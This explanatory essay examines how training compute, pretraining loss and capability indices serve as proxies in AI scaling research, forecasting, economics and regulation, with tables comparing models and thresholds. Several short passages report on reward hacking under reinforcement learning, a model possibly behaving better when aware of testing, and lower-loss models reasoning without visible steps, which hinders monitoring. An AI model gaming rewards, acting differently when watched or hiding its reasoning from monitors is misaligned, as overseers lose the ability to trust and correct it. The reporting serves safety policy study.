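MIRI's draft agreement is meant to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need advance approval and have to accept monitoring, and an international body could pause the runs. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. People could keep using existing models of any size and train them further within that limit. Negotiators could add exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

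MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly but, like Heim and Koessler, it settled on compute because developers can calculate it before training. Testing the finished model could come too late, since a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Inspectors can also check how much compute was used by monitoring the chips.

The limit is a cautious guess. MIRI says nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, and compares continuing to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the driver should brake. It therefore set the limit well below the compute used to train the leading models, though it doesn't consider those models dangerous in the way a superintelligence would be. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI also worries that leading models are close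 to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons or doing AI research without people. It set the lower figure of 10^22 FLOP high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

A low limit is harder to enforce, because 1,000 chips are easier to hide than 100,000. The agreement would require monitoring for clusters of about 16 H100 chips, although MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably find clusters that small. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running continuously at peak speed would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. At the rate Meta got from its chips, they would need about five years. But at that rate they could perform 10^22 operations in 18 days, so a small group could secretly carry out a run that is supposed to have approval.

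Algorithmic progress is the bigger problem, because a limit that looks strict when negotiators choose it could be fairly loose by the time it takes effect. MIRI assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls at least threefold a year, and that an agreement would take one or two years to come into effect. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as good as one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the earlier methods, more than twice R1's total. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would match a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

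From that day the agreement would also restrict research on algorithms. Developers with approved runs could use only methods that existed before the agreement. MIRI admits that governments would still be betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the old methods, or with 10^22 FLOP and whatever methods researchers discover illegally.

If the research ban held, compute would become a better proxy than it is now, because scaling laws assume that methods and data stay the same. But the agreement depends most on this ban, which is also the hardest part to check, because an idea for a better algorithm is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

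### Prediction loss

In September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In November he proposed that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

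He also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which AI companies usually keep secret. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 per cent. An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026, with a loss of 0.732, typically gave it about 48 per cent.

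A loss limit has a clear advantage over a compute limit, because a developer can't stay within it simply by training more efficiently. Better algorithms and cleaner data also lower the loss. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts this. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his reply to Pachocki by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he considers total training compute a much worse guide to capability than loss. He thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run.

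Kaplan (2026) nevertheless argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He published Anthropic's losses in the same post, on 4 December. The table pairs some of the two companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them. Each company measured loss on its own data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

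| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.238 | 175.8 |
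| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The first drawback Kaplan identifies is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Across larger differences in loss, lower loss does go with higher scores. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss usually shows the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum. The minimum is enough for a testing trigger, because a model with a very low loss is certainly worth testing, but a limit also requires knowing the maximum, because it works only if the models it allows are safe.

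The second drawback is that a developer can make loss look worse while sacrificing almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or adding other training objectives, neither of which has to weaken the finished model. To get a low capability score, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that auditors could detect more easily.

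Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives every Z a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice this trick. Auditors would find it harder to decide whether a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once is gaming the measure or has found a better method.

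Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. If a developer designs the rewards badly in even one of its thousands of training environments, the model can learn to chase a high score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic gave four models of different sizes the same post-training, then audited them automatically for misaligned behaviour. The average score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan concedes. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better for that reason.

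Some evidence also supports Pachocki's side. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. If the danger is hidden reasoning, loss may track that danger more closely than it tracks general capability. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve as well, but nobody has shown that they will keep up.

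How much would a loss limit slow things down? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Their release dates run from January 2025 to July 2026. He fitted a straight-line formula:

capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The yearly gain among models with the same perplexity, c, was 6.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year. Models at fixed perplexity therefore improved 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same ratio holds for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

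Ivanov isn't sure it holds, especially once companies under a limit move their effort into post-training. His sample also starts after the invention of reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from GPT-4o to o1, which added about 15 points with no change in loss. But even half speed would give safety researchers more time.

OpenAI's past prediction losses suggest that the effect of a limit on loss would depend heavily on when companies adopted it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have held back little of what OpenAI released between 2023 and late 2025. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early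 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. According to Epoch AI, the capability index had already sped up in April 2024, when OpenAI's losses were barely changing.

Some of the apparent acceleration in loss could be an artefact. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the shape of the curve. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov tested this objection on open models and got about the same result with code, web pages and other text.

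Comparing companies requires a common test because they split text into tokens differently, which changes the average error per token. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily, but Pachocki did not propose anyone to run the test or rule on disputes. They support his proposal anyway, as a first standard that companies could improve. Their main worry is an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better algorithms without using them in large runs. Capabilities could then jump if one of the companies broke the agreement or a rival stole the discoveries.

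### Share of compute

Dean and Larsen would slow the research that produces those discoveries. Their plan measures what a company does with all its chips, including those never used for a final training run. It doesn't restrict the size or loss of any model.

A company would log all the work its chips do, in chip-hours, with details such as who started it, which chips it used and, for research, the code and data. It would convert these hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then identify which work was capabilities research. This would include experiments on algorithms, training more capable models, preparing their data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. It would not include serving customers, checking for misuse, or research that does little to increase capabilities, though the compute used for customers' conversations would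 count if the company later trained on them.

The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research. An outside auditor would verify the report. In Dean and Larsen's example, a limit reduces capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute and raises the share that serves customers to 51 per cent.

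A company could cheat by renting chips elsewhere or by labelling capabilities research as safety research, and the two are already hard to tell apart. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, since a limit would give companies strong reasons to exploit loopholes. They think the error could stay at around 6 per cent with additional auditing. They want companies to report through a channel where they can be punished for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires and moving to financial disclosures or a law with real penalties.

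Even if a company reports its research share honestly, it can stay within the limit and still do more research every year as its total compute grows. Cutting research from 66 to 20 per cent of compute reduces it by a factor of 3.3. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so its research compute would return to the original amount in about ten months. To keep research from growing after that, the limit would have to fall every year or apply to total compute as well.

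The effect also depends on whether compute for experiments is the bottleneck in AI research, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If it is, cutting that compute by 70 per cent would slow progress sharply. The slowdown would be smaller if people could make up for much of the lost compute by choosing experiments more carefully. Using AI systems as researchers would not get round the limit, because the compute that runs them counts towards it.

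The plan also has an overhang, because a company could switch its chips back to research at any time. Larsen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the plan, still prefer it to a loss limit alone and would combine the two. Neither limit fully meets the standard for a limit. A loss limit doesn't capture abilities that come from later training, and a company that spends 20 per cent of its compute on research can still build a dangerous model, though later than it otherwise would.

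### Loss and capability scores outside the laboratory

Economists and legislators both use training compute because they lack a better measure, though loss or a capability index would at least account for improvements in algorithms.

Loss would be of little use to an economist because it has no market price, as compute does, and nobody has measured how many tasks a given reduction in loss would automate. MIRI calls loss meaningless in itself until somebody connects it to real-world abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about Pachocki's chart, writing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's chart also omits the compute used to train each model, which Raschka would like to see. Without it, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods, and economists need to separate the two in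 a growth model.

A capability index is closer to what economists want, since it comes from tests of actual tasks. The method developed by Ho and colleagues gives each model a number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how quickly scores rise with capability. An S-shaped curve relates these numbers to the model's score. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores about as well as random guessing, and one far above it gets nearly everything right. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can place two models on one scale even if no benchmark has been run on both.

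But the scale has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain might let firms automate many jobs at one level and almost none at another. Economists would have to measure which tasks firms hand over to AI at each score. Those measurements would be a better basis for a model like GATE than a guess about compute thresholds, but economists would still need compute figures to calculate what the AI labour costs.

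The main difficulty for legislators is again timing, since nobody can test a model before it exists. Forecasts might help. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple formula predicts accuracy on several popular benchmarks from training compute. But their formula assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and a forecast based on pretraining compute would leave out gains from later reinforcement learning.

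A law would also have to specify whose index it means. Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal set-up, but tested OpenAI's models in the form available to the public. A legal index would need public rules for running the tests. It would also need some secret questions because, as Ho and colleagues warn, developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it better at anything else.

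Kaplan would combine several measures, according to 机器之心. Companies would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, since the most important models may never go on sale. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of the work of developing models deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

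Legislators could use several of these measures as triggers at different stages. A regulator would use planned compute to decide which runs to watch, check the loss after pretraining to see whether the model was better than expected, and apply the index and monitoring tests once the model was finished. Setting a limit on any of these measures would require evidence of the level at which a model becomes dangerous, which none of the three proposals provides.

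## What the fields learned from each other through compute, and what the shared number hid

Engineers, forecasters, economists and legislators all count operations because what they care about is harder to measure. The table compares how they use these counts. The period given for each group is how long compute must keep tracking what that group cares about.

| Use | What people count | What it stands for | Period | What would make the proxy fail |
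|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Operations in one training run | A lower pretraining loss | One project | New methods, or gains from later training |
| Biological anchors | Operations in a brain's lifetime or in evolution | How hard it is to produce a mind by learning or search | 2020 to 2100 | Brains and chips that need very different amounts |
| Davidson's model and GATE | Effective compute of the largest run | The share of tasks AI can do | Years to decades | Tasks that don't become automatable in step with compute |
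| Restrepo's theory | Operations per second in the whole economy | Labour that can replace people | The long run, with no dates | Essential work that no amount of compute can do |
| EU AI Act | All operations used to build a model before release | High capabilities, and through them systemic risk | Until the Commission changes the figure | Equally capable models trained with less |
| SB 53 and similar state laws | Operations in training, including reinforcement learning | Being at the frontier | Until the legislature changes the figure | Frontier models trained with less |
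| MIRI's limit | Operations in one training run | Closeness to superintelligence | As long as the agreement lasts | Better algorithms, developed in secret |

Much of the trouble arises because engineers and laws rely on a number for different lengths of time. An engineer needs the relation between compute and loss to hold for only one project and can fit a new curve for the next, but a law keeps the same threshold for years while methods improve. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California not to use training compute alone, name two further weaknesses that matter mainly for laws. Models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, take vastly different amounts of compute, and a count of operations doesn't reflect how many people use a model.

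### One model, four readings

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and people in all four fields could start from that figure.

An engineer would use it to predict loss. With Besiroglu's corrected constants, Hoffmann's formula gives a loss about 0.075 above the lowest possible for a model of that size trained on that much text. The real figure will differ because Meta's data differed from Hoffmann's, but an engineer can measure it when the run ends.

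A forecaster converts the count into effective compute, the amount that the methods of a base year would have needed to match the model. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2024, the model's effective compute was about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is a third of Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and a ten-millionth of her median for the medium horizon. If algorithms improved by about 30 per cent a year, as Cotra assumed, it was only about 10^26 FLOP.

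An economist wants to know what the model costs and how much work it can do. Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours come to about $35 million at the price of $1.14 an hour used earlier. In GATE, with Davidson's training requirements, a model like this adds nothing to the share of tasks AI can do, because that share doesn't start to rise until 10^32 FLOP. The economist also can't work out the cost of running the model from the training count alone, because that cost depends on the number of parameters.

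A European regulator presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities because the figure exceeds 10^25. California's threshold is 10^26, so the model creates no duties there. MIRI's inspectors would have stopped the run before it was 3 per cent complete.

### The same capability for a sixth of the compute

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a sixth each year. At that rate, another developer could match Llama's capability a year later with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

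| Reading | Llama 3.1 405B | The later model |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer: distance from the lowest possible loss, by the old formula | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Forecaster: effective compute, by 2020 methods | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Economist: cost of chip time | $35 million | $6 million |
| EU AI Act | Presumption applies | No presumption |
| SB 53 | Below the line | Below the line |
| MIRI's limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

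The forecaster's conclusion still holds, but only by definition, because the sixfold fall in the count and the sixfold rise in efficiency cancel out. The outlook for the next model changes, however, because a developer who uses as much compute as Meta did now gets six times the effective compute.

The engineer has to fit a new formula because the old one underestimates the later model, and even a new one may not be enough. Ho and colleagues measured their sixfold gain on benchmarks. If much of that gain came from reasoning training, the later model could match Llama on them despite having a worse pretraining loss.

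For the economist, the lower cost means that more companies can afford to train such a model. The effect on wages is less clear because it depends on the model's size. If the saving came with a smaller model, as Hoffmann's rule suggests, the model would have about 2.4 times fewer parameters and cost less to run, so the limit on wages in Restrepo's theory would fall. If the developer instead used cleaner text to train a model of the same size, running costs and the wage limit would not change.

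The European presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply to the later model, even though it can do what Llama could and more people can afford to train it. The Commission would have to find the model and designate it. At the same rate of progress, MIRI's ban would cover models of this capability for just over two years, after which developers could train them without crossing 10^24 FLOP.

A developer could also get below the EU threshold without a better algorithm, by using more compute for each answer. In GATE's example, a hundredfold increase in inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. At that rate, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would match Llama if it used about 36 times as much compute for each answer. The regulator would see the same training compute whether the developer used a better algorithm or longer answers. The difference matters to the economist,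 because a better algorithm makes AI labour cheaper while longer answers make it more expensive.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest an imperfect remedy: adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, with a weight on each. GATE's exchange rate would give inference half the weight of training. But inference compute varies from one user to the next, so a developer couldn't calculate the sum before release as easily as it can calculate training compute.

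### Rival measures of algorithmic progress

People also use the rate of algorithmic progress as a shared number, though it can mean several things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on the efficiency of language models, lists three sources that put the halving time of compute needs at eight, six and seven and a half months. The figures are close, but the essay argues that two of them describe training, and are misleading for different reasons, while the third describes the cost of running models and comes mostly from distilling large models into small ones. An economist who wants the price of AI labour should use the figure for running costs, but a forecaster would be wrong to use it to calculate effective training compute.

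Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the test used. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that better methods had recently multiplied effective compute by somewhat less than 3 a year when measured on loss, and by about 4.5 when measured on useful tasks such as software engineering. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets a factor of between 16 and 60 a year from models released in 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, and includes gains from post-training.

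The difference matters for the AI Act because a developer could match Llama with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months at the threefold rate, nine months at the sixfold rate, or four months at the sixtyfold rate. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities spreading needs the catch-up rate, while a forecaster trying to date the first transformative AI needs the frontier rate.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of either. Davidson gives an example, with made-up numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves less than a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but three-quarters of it in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

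Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. The American think tank CNAS projects that the cost of training a model of any given capability will fall to about a thousandth of the original within five years. Llama's $35 million would become $35,000. Yet the cost would then fall by a factor of about four each year from chips and methods together, which is slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate for methods alone.

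### Which findings crossed between fields

Most of the documented exchanges began with engineers' measurements.

| From | To | What crossed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's scaling law | Cotra's anchors | More training data per parameter | She raised her estimate for a brain-sized model |
| OpenAI's study of image classifiers | Cotra's anchors | A rate of algorithmic progress | She chose a slower rate, and her dates came out late |
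| Epoch AI's trend data | Crox's review of the anchors | A faster rate of algorithmic progress | The date moved to 2030 |
| Cotra's anchors | Davidson's growth model | The compute needed for AGI | It fixed the point of full automation |
| Carlsmith's brain estimate | Korinek and Suh | The brain's finite computing capacity | A possible end to the supply of harder human tasks |
| Ho's 2024 study | GATE | A rate of software progress | An input to the model |
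| Data on who trains small models | The European Commission | Models below 10^23 FLOP were mostly research projects | It raised its line for general-purpose models tenfold |
| Epoch AI's database | Kumar and Manning | The training compute of past models | A forecast of how many models will cross each legal line |

Errors spread the same way. Davidson, for example, took from Cotra a rate of software progress that was too slow. Anyone who found their forecasts broadly similar might have thought that one supported the other, even though both used the same rate.

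Some forecasting work has also borrowed from economics. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start with a model of how investment in compute leads to better algorithms. They combine it with the steady growth of compute and of METR's time horizon since 2019, and derive that the two must grow in proportion. A forecaster who accepts this must lower their forecast for AI agents if companies run short of money or chips.

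Influence on legal thresholds is harder to document. The Commission explained 10^25 by referring to GPT-4 and Gemini, and Biden's administration chose a figure above every model on the market. Neither explanation involves the brain or a growth model, although officials may have read Cotra or Davidson without mentioning it. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP equals Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime, but this looks like a coincidence, because MIRI explained its choice by comparison with existing models and its founder had rejected Cotra's anchors.

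The American figure seems to have spread largely because lawmakers copied it from one another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a standard for additional scrutiny.

Engineering evidence may now be changing what companies ask for. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on the day of the company's disclosure. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which none of the three states has adopted. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

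Legal scholars use more engineering research than the statutes reflect. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* relies on estimates that the compute used for leading models grew four- or fivefold a year and that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. It also reports that the ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly during the development of GPT-3, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 links its own compute threshold to an ability in this way.

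The same article suggests that a court could use training compute as evidence of whether a developer should have foreseen a harm. Compute would then be a proxy for what the company should have known, rather than for what its model can do.

### Epoch AI and the shared data

Much of the evidence comes from one organisation, Epoch AI. Its *AI scaling* page describes its public database of more than 3,700 models, going back to 1950, as the largest of its kind. The database is a repository in Star and Griesemer's sense. Epoch also publishes the capability index, built GATE and ran the simulations for Davidson's model.

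A common source helps people in different fields compare the same models, but any errors in it affect all of them. Epoch AI's database leaves out compute for synthetic data, which the EU includes, so a figure copied from it may not be correct under EU law. Epoch AI also warns that its projections will probably miss more models as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or well documented. A regulator with an ageing threshold would therefore have the poorest data on the models just above it.

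Google DeepMind funded the study behind the sixfold estimate, and DeepMind staff co-wrote it. The code is public, so others can check the result.

Secrecy is a bigger problem than funding. Kaplan says that labs rarely share even their pretraining losses. When developers don't publish their compute, outsiders have to estimate it from indirect evidence. Vladimir Nesov, who posts such estimates on the forum LessWrong, guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based partly on assumptions about what Anthropic earns from running its models.

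Anthropic's disclosure made Nesov revise that estimate. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he now guesses about 450 billion active parameters and half as many training tokens per parameter as before. By the 6ND formula, that comes to roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of his earlier estimate. He also changed his assumptions about number format and utilisation.

Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so the largest could still be above 10^26 FLOP. His *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for one of them, probably Mythos 5. According to EconoTimes, Sacks cited a similar figure, 10^27, when he attacked the lower threshold.

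According to backslashN in the thread, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, which California's SB 53 also counts. The models below 10^26 therefore seem to fall outside the law's definition.

backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring chips, since a smaller hidden cluster might be enough to train a leading model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take.

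Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, and Pachocki, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the losses of OpenAI's models give rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand". Both companies published losses anyway, but without enough information for an outsider to plot loss against compute. OpenAI released losses for 13 models without the compute used to train them, according to Cotra and Denain, and Anthropic said only that most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

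If the leading developers stopped publishing altogether, forecasters and economists would lose the most, because they can't estimate algorithmic progress without knowing how much compute particular models took. Engineers would still have their own company's records, though Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that companies don't necessarily track exact totals. The Commission would still receive notifications.

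Epoch AI already does much of its work on measures other than training compute. Of the ten items that its *Our latest work* lists from 4 November to 3 December 2026, most concern chips, data centres, spending or capability, and none is about the training compute of a particular model. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the cost of chip time worked out for Llama, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $90 million, so a year of spending at the third-quarter rate would pay for more than 400 such runs. Most of the money must go on experiments, customers and other work that the training count for a released model leaves out.

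Auditors could fill part of the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, proposes that independent auditors see confidential records, including how a company allocates its compute. An auditor could confirm to a regulator that a model is below a compute threshold without revealing its training compute to competitors, but economists and forecasters would still need the figure itself.

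### The example of climate sensitivity

Climate scientists and governments have shared a number, climate sensitivity, in a similar way for decades. It is how much the Earth's surface warms in response to more carbon dioxide, usually a doubling of its concentration. In *Boundary Objects*, a chapter on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, Lahn draws on a 1998 study by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues to describe how the meaning of climate sensitivity shifted.

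Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models. When they began writing reports for policymakers, they used it to summarise how much warming to expect, and gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, presented this range to governments at the first UN climate conference in Berlin in 1995. By then people were treating climate sensitivity as a measurable property of the climate. Governments' interest gave scientists a reason to estimate it more precisely.

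Training compute has had a similar history. Engineers used it as a budget, and legislators took it up as a sign of capability and set thresholds for it. Those thresholds then created demand for research, such as forecasts of how many models would cross them and the study of thresholds done for the European Commission.

But climate sensitivity gives the warming expected from a stated increase in carbon dioxide, with a range for the uncertainty. A figure of 10^25 FLOP is more like a concentration of carbon dioxide with no estimate of the warming it causes. The equivalent of climate sensitivity would be the rise in capability from a tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated something like this from the Llama families. Unlike the warming effect of carbon dioxide, this rise changes when developers change their methods, so somebody would have to keep revising the estimate.

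### Can an exact count be a boundary object?

A number that looks exact, such as a count of operations, can be a boundary object, even though Star and Griesemer wrote that groups use such objects loosely when they share them. One example from climate policy is Global Warming Potential, which converts an amount of another greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

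The conversion gives an exact number, but the number depends on how many years of warming it covers, because some gases stay in the atmosphere much longer than others. The IPCC's first report gave values for three periods "as candidates for discussion". Governments soon treated the metric as a fact and used it to calculate emission limits and trade carbon credits. Lahn still counts it as a boundary object, because scientists could keep treating it as an open question while governments relied on it.

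Exact compute figures involve similar choices. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The EU counts much more than that run. The training compute of the largest Qwen3 model is half the EU threshold if one counts only the parameters active for each token, and five times the threshold if one also counts the idle ones.

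A precise figure can therefore be a boundary object, but people may give it more authority than it deserves. Lahn and Sundqvist discuss a court in The Hague that ordered the Dutch government to raise its 2020 emissions-reduction target from 17 to 25 per cent. The court relied on a norm "deemed necessary in climate science", although a country's fair share of the cuts is also a political question.

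The same two researchers studied the "Bali Box", a set of IPCC figures for how much developed countries would have to cut emissions to keep warming below 2 °C. Lahn recounts that a fairly broad group of negotiators accepted the figures at first. Then the scientists who had produced them published figures for developing countries too. Critics attacked these as unfair, and the Bali Box lost its authority. A compute threshold also contains a judgement about how much risk to accept and who should pay to reduce it. The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic over 10^25 is largely about that judgement, so better measurements of compute would not end it.

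### Do different meanings do any harm?

An engineer can fit a scaling law without any opinion on systemic risk, just as the trappers at Berkeley did not need to understand Grinnell's theory. It may not matter that the fields mean different things by compute, as long as each checks how well compute predicts what it cares about.

This is a good defence of engineers, who compare their forecasts with the next training run, and of Restrepo, whose propositions don't depend on any particular measurement of compute. But Davidson and Epoch had to assume how many more tasks AI can do with each increase in compute, and the official reasons for the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds include no estimate of danger. In both cases, people used the engineers' number without checking whether it predicted what they wanted to know.

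The word "threshold" may also be causing confusion. California's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack because of a threshold in the law's definition of an incident, but according to IT之家's summary, McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. A legislator who heard only McCandlish's account might lower the compute threshold and leave the definition unchanged.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes choosing a measure for a law as a trade-off between how well the measure predicts risk and how hard it is to collect. Training compute is easy to measure reliably but may predict risk poorly, while statistics on how people use a released model may predict it well but are hard to get.

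To check a compute threshold, a regulator would have to find out how often models on each side of it have dangerous abilities. Existing laws make this difficult because the threshold also determines who has to report. The Commission and the Californian authorities will learn much more about models above their thresholds, many of which may turn out to be harmless, than about models below them, where a mistake could do more damage. Testing a random sample of the models below the thresholds would provide some of the missing evidence, and would cost much less than extending every duty to all of them.
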